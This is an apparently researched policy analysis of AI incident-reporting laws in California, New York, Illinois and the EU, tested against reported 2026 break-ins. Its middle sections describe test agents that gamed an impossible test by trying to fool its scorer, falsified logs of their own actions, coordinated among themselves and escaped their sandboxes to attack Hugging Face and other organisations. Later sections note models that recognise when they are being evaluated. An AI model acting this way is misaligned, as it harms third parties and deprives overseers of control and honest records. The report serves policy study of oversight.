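California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) lists the shorter deadline among the marked differences between New York's law and California's.

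The states also start the reporting period at different points. California counts from discovery, as Ortega does, and so allows the same delay while lawyers decide whether the event qualifies. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a slow legal review does not extend the deadline. In New York, the period runs from either that point or a "determination" that an incident has occurred, and the law does not specify which governs when the two fall on different days.

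In all three states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This resembles Ortega's 24-hour notice but covers far less, because the event must already be a critical safety incident. Every entry in the definition of that term, except the one on deception, requires actual harm. If a developer learns that a user is preparing to attack a hospital with its model's help, and nobody has been harmed yet, these laws do not require the developer to tell the authorities within 24 hours, though most developers would presumably call the police anyway.

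### What the states receive and what they may reveal

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Illinois requires developers to notify both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, which includes its homeland security office.

A report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may amend its report as it learns more, but does not have to. None of the three statutes requires a root cause analysis. New York's office could require more without new legislation, because the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including for information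 after a critical safety incident.

State officials may pass reports to other public bodies but are not required to. The California and Illinois texts name the federal government as one possible recipient. A federal security agency would therefore depend on a state official choosing to forward the report, unless the developer contacted it directly.

The public cannot obtain incident reports through the states' open-records laws. The California Legislature justified this by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Each state will instead produce an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information, which it will publish or at least send to its legislature and governor. California's summaries start on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 1 January 2028. Illinois must produce its first by 1 January 2029.

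### Penalties and other differences between the states

A large developer that fails to report in California faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

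Older summaries of the RAISE Act give much higher maximum penalties. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* records that the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The amendment repealed and replaced that text. The original bill, S. 6953-B, also covered a broader range of events, such as the theft of model weights or a critical failure of technical controls, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It would have covered many near misses. The final act keeps the original's 72-hour deadline but applies it to California's narrower list of events.

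None of the three laws offers a safe harbour for developers that report in good faith. The problem is most obvious in Illinois, where the Attorney General receives the reports and also brings the lawsuits.

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement that names a main contact for official inquiries and two substitutes. Ortega called for named contacts on both sides, and this requirement provides the developer's. Developers must also pay the cost of administering the law.

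Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a compulsory annual audit the law's most notable addition. From 2028, an independent auditor must check whether each large developer has a published safety framework and complies with it. The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditor may notice when a company has no working method of detecting them. The audit does not cover the law's incident-reporting section, which binds developers from 1 January 2027.

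All three states would let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead if the state designates one that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for models, which are trained networks, and systems, which are products built with them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which are those meant for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or the safe operation of a water supply. A chatbot company could be subject to Article 55 for its model without having a high-risk system.

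Both duties concern a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. A single death can be enough, even if a human was in control. Like the OECD's wording, it also covers breaches of rights, many of which a national security agency has no reason to see.

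#### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Providers of either kind of model must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

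Article 55 sets no number of days. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice fills this gap with deadlines that depend on the type of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights (when a model copies its own weights to the outside);
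- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The time limit starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, the company should report, among other things, the chain of events, its response and a root cause analysis.

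A death has a longer reporting deadline than a cyberattack that kills nobody, which is odd unless the main purpose is to contain damage. An attack on infrastructure may still be spreading, and it may take days to discover that a model contributed to a death.

The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches is especially useful for national security, because signatories would have to report the theft of model weights to the AI Office within days. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not include that category, so a provider that had not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a theft that caused no harm.

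#### Article 73 and the postponed rules

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes.

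In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73. Under the draft, "indirectly" includes harm that follows when a person relies on a system's output. In one example, a system misreads a medical scan, which leads the doctor to make a wrong decision that harms the patient.

For now, Article 73 has little to apply to. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery. The postponement does not affect Article 55.

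The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million in the EU for an omission that would cost it at most $3 million in New York. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 73.

### The rules side by side

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 |
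| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations) | Frontier developers with a link to New York | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed over 10^25 operations) | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
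| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
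| Secrecy | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and security | Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and security |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million (large developers only) | $1 million, then $3 million (large developers only) | $1 million, then $3 million (large developers only) | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Set by each country |

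### An attack on a water utility

An invented case shows how the rules in the table differ. A user asks a frontier model to find flaws in the control software of a water utility and to write code that exploits them. The user runs the code, studies the results and decides each next step. Pumps fail, and the utility has to cut off supply for four days. Repairs and losses come to $20 million, but nobody is hurt. The developer is large, offers the model in all four jurisdictions, and finds the conversations in its records a week later. In this example, all the rules are in force, and the utility is in whichever jurisdiction is under discussion.

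In California, New York and Illinois, the developer does not have to report the attack, because it fits none of the statutes' categories of reportable incident. Nobody stole the model's weights. The developer did not lose control of the model in the statutes' sense, since the model did what its user asked, and in any case nobody was injured. The model did not deceive its developer, though the user may have lied to the model. The attack also does not count as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, because the damage was one-fiftieth of the $1 billion threshold and a human supervised the attack throughout.

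Even $1.5 billion in damage would not have made the attack reportable. It would have passed the threshold, but the user's supervision would still have kept the attack outside the definition. A resident's death from lack of clean water would not have made it reportable either, because there would still have been no loss of control. The developer would have had a clear duty to report only if the user had given the model a general goal and left it to attack on its own, and the attack had either caused more than $1 billion in damage or killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

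An autonomous attack that caused only $20 million in damage is harder to classify. A risk most naturally "materialises" when the feared event happens, which here means a disaster above the threshold. A cautious lawyer might still advise the developer to report the attack because it could count as a small instance of a catastrophic risk. As AI agents do more of the work in cyberattacks, more cases will depend on the meaning of "meaningful" human oversight, which none of the three statutes defines.

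Under Article 55, the developer almost certainly has to report the attack, because $20 million in damage to a utility is serious harm to property. The Act includes incidents that lead to harm indirectly, so the developer probably couldn't avoid reporting by arguing that the user caused the harm. Under the Code, the deadline would probably be five days because the event was a cyberattack. It would be two days if the attack had permanently destroyed part of the system, but the disruption was probably not "irreversible" because supply returned after four days.

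Article 73 does not apply to the developer, because criminal use alone does not make a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk system. If the utility had been using a high-risk AI system to control its pumps and that system had malfunctioned, Article 73 would require the system's supplier to report the incident.

So the same event produces one report in Europe and none in the United States. An American agency trying to protect other water utilities could learn about the attack from the victim, or from a developer that chose to report it, but the agency would not receive the developer's records under these three laws.

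### Near misses, testing and internal use

The three American laws require developers to report near misses only under the rule on deception. If a model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, and this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if no harm follows. The rule gives unusually early warning, but only for part of one threat. For example, it would not apply if a model broke out of its test environment without trying to deceive anyone.

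The state laws don't require developers to report misuse that is stopped before it causes harm. If a model gave a group expert-level help with a pathogen, and the police arrested them the day before they planned to release it, the developer would not have to report the incident. Under Ortega's proposal, it would have to if the developer had claimed that its safeguards would prevent such help.

The EU's definition likewise requires actual harm. Under the Code, the AI Office may learn of near misses through the updated safety reports, or through a report on a serious incident if they appear connected to it. Only the Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches would make a theft that had not yet hurt anyone reportable on its own.

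The American laws are clearer on internal use. Their definition of a critical safety incident does not require deployment, and the reporting form must cover whether the incident arose from internal use. Large developers must also give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal a worrying pattern before any reportable incident occurs. But the developer chooses what to assess and how to summarise it, and officials who read only the summary may not learn of particular events.

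The American laws also cover testing, except for deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report successful tests for deception. It should not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, since that test was not designed to elicit deception, but a developer that described its tests broadly enough might claim otherwise.

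European law is less settled on whether developers must report incidents that occur before a model's release. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, and the Act's preamble refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. If an unreleased model did serious damage during a test, the provider could cite the exclusion to argue that it need not report, and the AI Office could cite the preamble and guidelines in response. The provider would have the stronger case because the exclusion is part of the binding text. The preamble also suggests that a model a company uses only for its internal processes may not count as being on the market, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service and do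 not affect anyone's rights.

### Military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act leaves EU countries responsible for their own national security.

The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not the kind of harm. If a criminal uses a commercial chatbot to attack a power grid, the developer still has to report a serious incident, even if it seriously harms national security. But the Act would not cover an accident with a system that a defence ministry uses only for targeting.

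The American states make a similar exception by leaving the federal government's lawful activity out of their definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency's lawful cyber operation with a frontier model went wrong, state officials would therefore probably receive no report under the catastrophic-risk rule. That may be reasonable, since the federal government would presumably know about its own operation, but the developer might see a fault that also affects its civilian customers.

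### Changes since August 2026

California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since August 2026, despite considerable pressure. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

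By the 30 September signing deadline, Newsom had signed 22 of the year's 25 major bills on privacy and AI, on subjects including AI auditing and chatbots, according to the National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). In October, state lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

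On 18 November California published recommendations for future legislation. They cover safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These are proposals, so the definition of a critical safety incident is still the one in the law that Newsom signed in 2025.

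New York and Illinois do not appear to have changed their reporting rules since August. Both laws are still weeks from taking effect, and New York could most easily broaden its reporting duty because it has rulemaking power. In California, the effect of SB 53 will depend largely on how officials apply its existing text. Ziosi and colleagues argue that how the state implements SB 53 will influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad, which is plausible given how closely New York and Illinois copied the law's definitions.

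## Did these laws catch the AI incidents of 2026?

These laws mostly did not catch the incidents. California officials concluded that the best-known one, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and they would probably have produced the same result because their definitions are almost word for word the same as California's. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. Other break-ins became public because a company chose to disclose them or journalists found out.

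### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never meant to release took part in the break-in. The prototype was responsible for most of the activity.

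Some of the tasks in the test were unintentionally impossible. Three researchers from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents behaved. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that agents with impossible tasks often looked for a way to cheat, and that about 1,200 agents discovered one another on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

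The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. In both accounts, nobody had told the agents to attack anyone.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. Most of the dates below come from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
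| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents in research runs reach the internet without permission. | An internal OpenAI team notices at about this time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in ExploitGym. | OpenAI's responders, who advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service. | OpenAI, which tells the software's maker the next day and resumes cyber testing on 7 July. |
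| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face, which catches the intrusion but cannot tell who is behind it. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent. | The public and law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data. | Neither company knows of the connection. |
| 19 July | A third alert concerns agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. | OpenAI's responders, who stop the test. |
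| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face. | Both companies. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role. | The public. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that the company reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had records that could identify the attacker, but took a week after the attack ended to make the connection. That was partly luck, because the alert on 19 July concerned activity that had played no part in the break-in. Developers are well placed to identify a runaway agent, but only once they have a reason to check.

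Outsiders could not measure the delay at first because, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. Wijk and colleagues could not answer it because the terms of their visit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's handling of the break-in. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

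### Why California's law did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and the hack clearly fell outside three of them.

**Model weights.** Neither report describes anyone stealing or altering a frontier model's weights. Even if someone had, the law would have required a report only if the theft or alteration resulted in death or bodily injury.

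**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. But this category, too, requires death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody.

The attack involved the kind of conduct that the catastrophic risk category requires, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But it was too small to qualify, because nothing in either report suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion or a threat to more than 50 lives.

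At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said the law left "gaping holes" because a cyberattack could be very significant without doing $1 billion in damage, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She applied that figure to loss of control, while the statute applies it to catastrophic risk. Her objection holds for both categories, because an AI system can break into a company and take its secrets without injuring anyone or causing a disaster.

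OpenAI was not exempt just because the agents were taking a test. In both the statute and the analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth category, deception. The exception is therefore narrower than Mission Local suggests when it describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report the incident even though it began in a test.

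#### Could the rule on deception have applied?

The fourth category is the hardest to dismiss because it applies even without injury or damage. It covers deception that is meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring and that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Wijk and colleagues report that agents put considerable effort into learning how to falsify or delete records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

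OpenAI could argue, though not strongly, that the agents were trying to deceive the test's scorer, not the company. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task honestly, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. However, OpenAI ran the scorer, and its staff rely on transcripts to find out what a model did. The statute's test also concerns the purpose of the deception, and arguably does not require the deception to succeed.

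The evaluation exception should not have helped OpenAI either. ExploitGym measures skill at exploiting software, and nobody designed it to elicit deception.

The final element, that the deception demonstrates the increased risk, is the most doubtful. The argument for reporting is that agents that can falsify their records while attacking another company are harder to stop, and OpenAI wrote that the capabilities on display represent "a critical shift in the security landscape". The argument against is that OpenAI's phrase describes the agents' ability to attack rather than their deception, and that small-scale edits made to pass a test are weak evidence of a danger to more than 50 people. The prototype was also running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

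The officials' conclusion is therefore defensible, but a cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report. Snow also spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings about the transcripts. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local, correctly, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but that statement does not address deception.

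#### What a report would have added

A compulsory report might have added little in this case. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. Bauer-Kahan thought OpenAI's promised account of the incident would probably be more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

Earlier reports could have been much more useful. If a rule like Ortega's had covered internal testing, and OpenAI had claimed in its national security case that its sandboxes would contain the models, the discovery on 5 July would have weakened that claim. OpenAI would then have had to notify the agency by 6 July, the day before it resumed testing and five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agency might have asked whether the repairs were good enough. It might equally have accepted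 OpenAI's assurances, since the company's own staff knew more than any official would and still decided to go ahead.

### The notice to the European Union

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published by the research organisation GovAI on 18 September 2026. This does not prove that the AI Act required the notice, because a company may report a doubtful case to be safe.

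The Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm, and stolen code and credentials may or may not count as serious harm to property. The Code of Practice fits the event better because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. A company following the Code would have had five days to report, from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement, to 25 July. OpenAI could have objected that the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument is stronger for the prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, if Sol was already on sale in Europe.

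European law also gives a company more reason to report when in doubt, because it sets no minimum amount of damage and allows much larger fines than California does.

Even so, GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent external investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with each other. A confidential notice to Brussels would not by itself have prompted OpenAI's competitors to check their own systems.

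### The other break-ins

Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that OpenAI's public disclosure prompted the company to review about 141,000 logs from its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, while Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access. The three organisations had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the test.

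The breaches dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The oldest had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months. No AI law required Anthropic to search its logs or publish what it found.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says that Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments. Guru denied this, saying the connection was already open. Her version would make it harder for a regulator to argue that the models had evaded control. She also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages reports about non-frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so that model's actions would not have had to be reported, however much damage they did.

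Constantin reports that Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to Mission Local, Meta's systems had also gained access to the production systems of outside organisations. Meta's disclosure did not result from SB 53, because the incidents did not trigger the law either.

Another case involving OpenAI became public only through journalists. In September, Reuters linked the company to a May incident in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it. Under the AI Act, the duty to report would have depended largely on how much harm the hijacking did.

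OpenAI's technical report also revealed smaller intrusions. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. During the July attack, agents used an account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage to either company.

GovAI infers gaps in the law because the public learned of these incidents through disclosures by companies and government evaluators, and through independent research. This inference is convincing for the Hugging Face case, because a state official confirmed that the law did not apply. It is weaker as a general argument, because SB 53 keeps reports confidential and California's first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027. A reporting law could work well for some time without the public hearing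 about any particular incident.

### Testing, training and deployed systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, and so were the Claude models. OpenAI's agents built their first message board in May during training. A reporting duty that began at deployment would not have covered any of these incidents, and neither would Ortega's proposal in its original form.

SB 53 missed the same events for another reason. Its reporting duty already covers internal use, but most of its incident categories require injury or enormous damage. A legislator would have to address both coverage and the threshold, because a law that covered testing but kept California's threshold would still have missed the break-in at Hugging Face.

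These incidents are weaker evidence of how often deployed systems cause harm. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its test logs, and a search of customers' conversations might have found different kinds of incidents. Developers also remove safeguards for tests like ExploitGym. After the break-in, OpenAI found that the rate at which its models attacked infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. It also ran its automatic review system on some of the agents' transcripts from the attack, and the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. Guru said that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the company's incidents.

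Both companies were assessing their own products, and even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a widely used service. If, hypothetically, agents misbehaved in 1% of test runs, that reduction would leave one run in 10,000, and a service handling a million comparable tasks a day would still have 100 cases daily. The true figure could be far lower, because few customers give a model long, impossible hacking tasks.

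Misuse of deployed models is also well documented. Guru described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 to spy on about 30 organisations, including government agencies. The model did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign, shut it down, told the victims and worked with the authorities. SB 53 was not yet in force, and even if it had been, it would probably not have required a report, because people were directing the operation and it caused no known deaths.

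Other cases are harder to assess. In late July, attackers broke into about 30 water systems in Minnesota in one night, and similar intrusions occurred in other states. Guru told the hearing that there was no known use of AI in these attacks. A later witness, Dr Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that an industry report had described an adversary using frontier models to scout such control systems and plan how to damage them. If he meant the same attacks, the two witnesses disagreed about whether AI was involved. A developer with relevant logs could help settle the question, but SB 53 would not require it to report what it found unless the attack met one of the four definitions.

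### Proposals to change the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

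The request addresses a weakness, because OpenAI had failed to act on what its monitoring showed in May and June. The word "could" is also useful because it would cover near misses. But the published wording includes monitoring and does not expressly include a lower reporting threshold. Under a California law that added the duty to monitor but kept the current definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have been more likely to discover the attack but would still not have had to report it. The wording also focuses on confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that shut down a pumping station without reading any of it.

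Competitors might object to the cost. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the executive Darren Kimura says that smaller companies may lack the resources to absorb it. OpenAI has admitted that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The state could limit the duty to large frontier developers, as it does with penalties, but a small company's agents can also break into other people's systems.

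Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Newsom's veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, which is plausible. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and Calvin adds that mandatory audits could have begun sooner. New York's original RAISE bill, which had a category for critical failures of technical controls, would also have fit the July events much better than SB 53 does, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether those events showed the increased risk that the bill required.

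Wiener next sought a pact among AI companies rather than an amendment. In September, he joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in calling on the companies to negotiate the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They did not regard the pact as a substitute for legislation.

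Newsom's office replied to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does require an annual review, with the first due by 1 January 2027. But the Department of Technology is required to review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who and what the law covers. The law missed the break-in because of its definition of a critical safety incident, which is not part of the required review. The legislature would have to change that definition itself.

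California still has other tools, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. Members of Congress had less success when they demanded records from OpenAI.

#### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report serious incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that the industry learns from them. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

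1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, so that companies report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the industry.

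The events of July directly support several of these. With better attribution, Hugging Face might have known about a week earlier whose agents had attacked it. Rules on preserving data would have helped Wijk and colleagues, whose records did not capture all of the agents' activity. The best evidence for sharing lessons comes from Anthropic, which found three breaches by searching its logs, but only after another company had described its own.

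The second recommendation would change more in Europe, where the status of pre-release testing is unclear, than in the American states, whose laws already cover internal use. The first recommendation matters most for California but is also the hardest to write into a statute. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, and its July test launched tens of thousands of agents. If every failed escape counted as a near miss, the state could receive more reports than its staff could read. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent reaches an outside system that its developer had tried to block. This rule would have covered the events of 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It would not have covered the takeover of OpenAI's internal software on 26 June, unless the agents had also used that software to get out.

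## Why rely on reports after release instead of approval before it?

Reports after release work best for harms that people can stop or repair, because real use reveals problems that testers did not foresee. They work badly for a sudden catastrophe, since the developer may have nothing to report until the damage is done. Approval before release could prevent such a catastrophe, but only if officials have tests that can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, and current tests are weak.

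The break-ins of 2026 do not settle the choice between reports and approval. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test inside OpenAI, so requiring a public authority to approve each release would not have prevented it. Such a requirement might even lead to more tests of that kind, because developers would need the results for approval.

### What tests before release miss

A test covers only what its designers thought to try. After release, customers connect a model to software the testers never saw and give it tasks nobody anticipated. If a model can use 50 tools, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and each could matter for some tasks and not others.

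*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes current evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc". Testers have few methods for drawing out what a model can do, and exams written for humans may be a poor guide to its abilities in real use.

Whether a test reveals a problem can depend on a small detail, as it did in an accident at Anthropic described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The company was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. If the practice page had loaded every time, the test would presumably have shown nothing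 wrong. The case also counts in favour of testing, since Anthropic found the behaviour in its own tests.

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Those models are now old, but Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.2 suggest that the problem has grown.

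A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act more safely in one. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues still considered the effects benign, though they warned that tests could come to underestimate harm. Tests can also overestimate harm, because a model may behave much better inside a finished product than in a raw test, as OpenAI found after the break-in at Hugging Face. An official who relied on tests might therefore refuse a reasonably safe product, or approve a dangerous one because the model had recognised the test.

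### Standards, delay and the grounds for refusal

An approval standard has to describe danger in advance, and that description quickly goes out of date. In February 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By May it had added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A legislature would struggle to revise a statute in three months.

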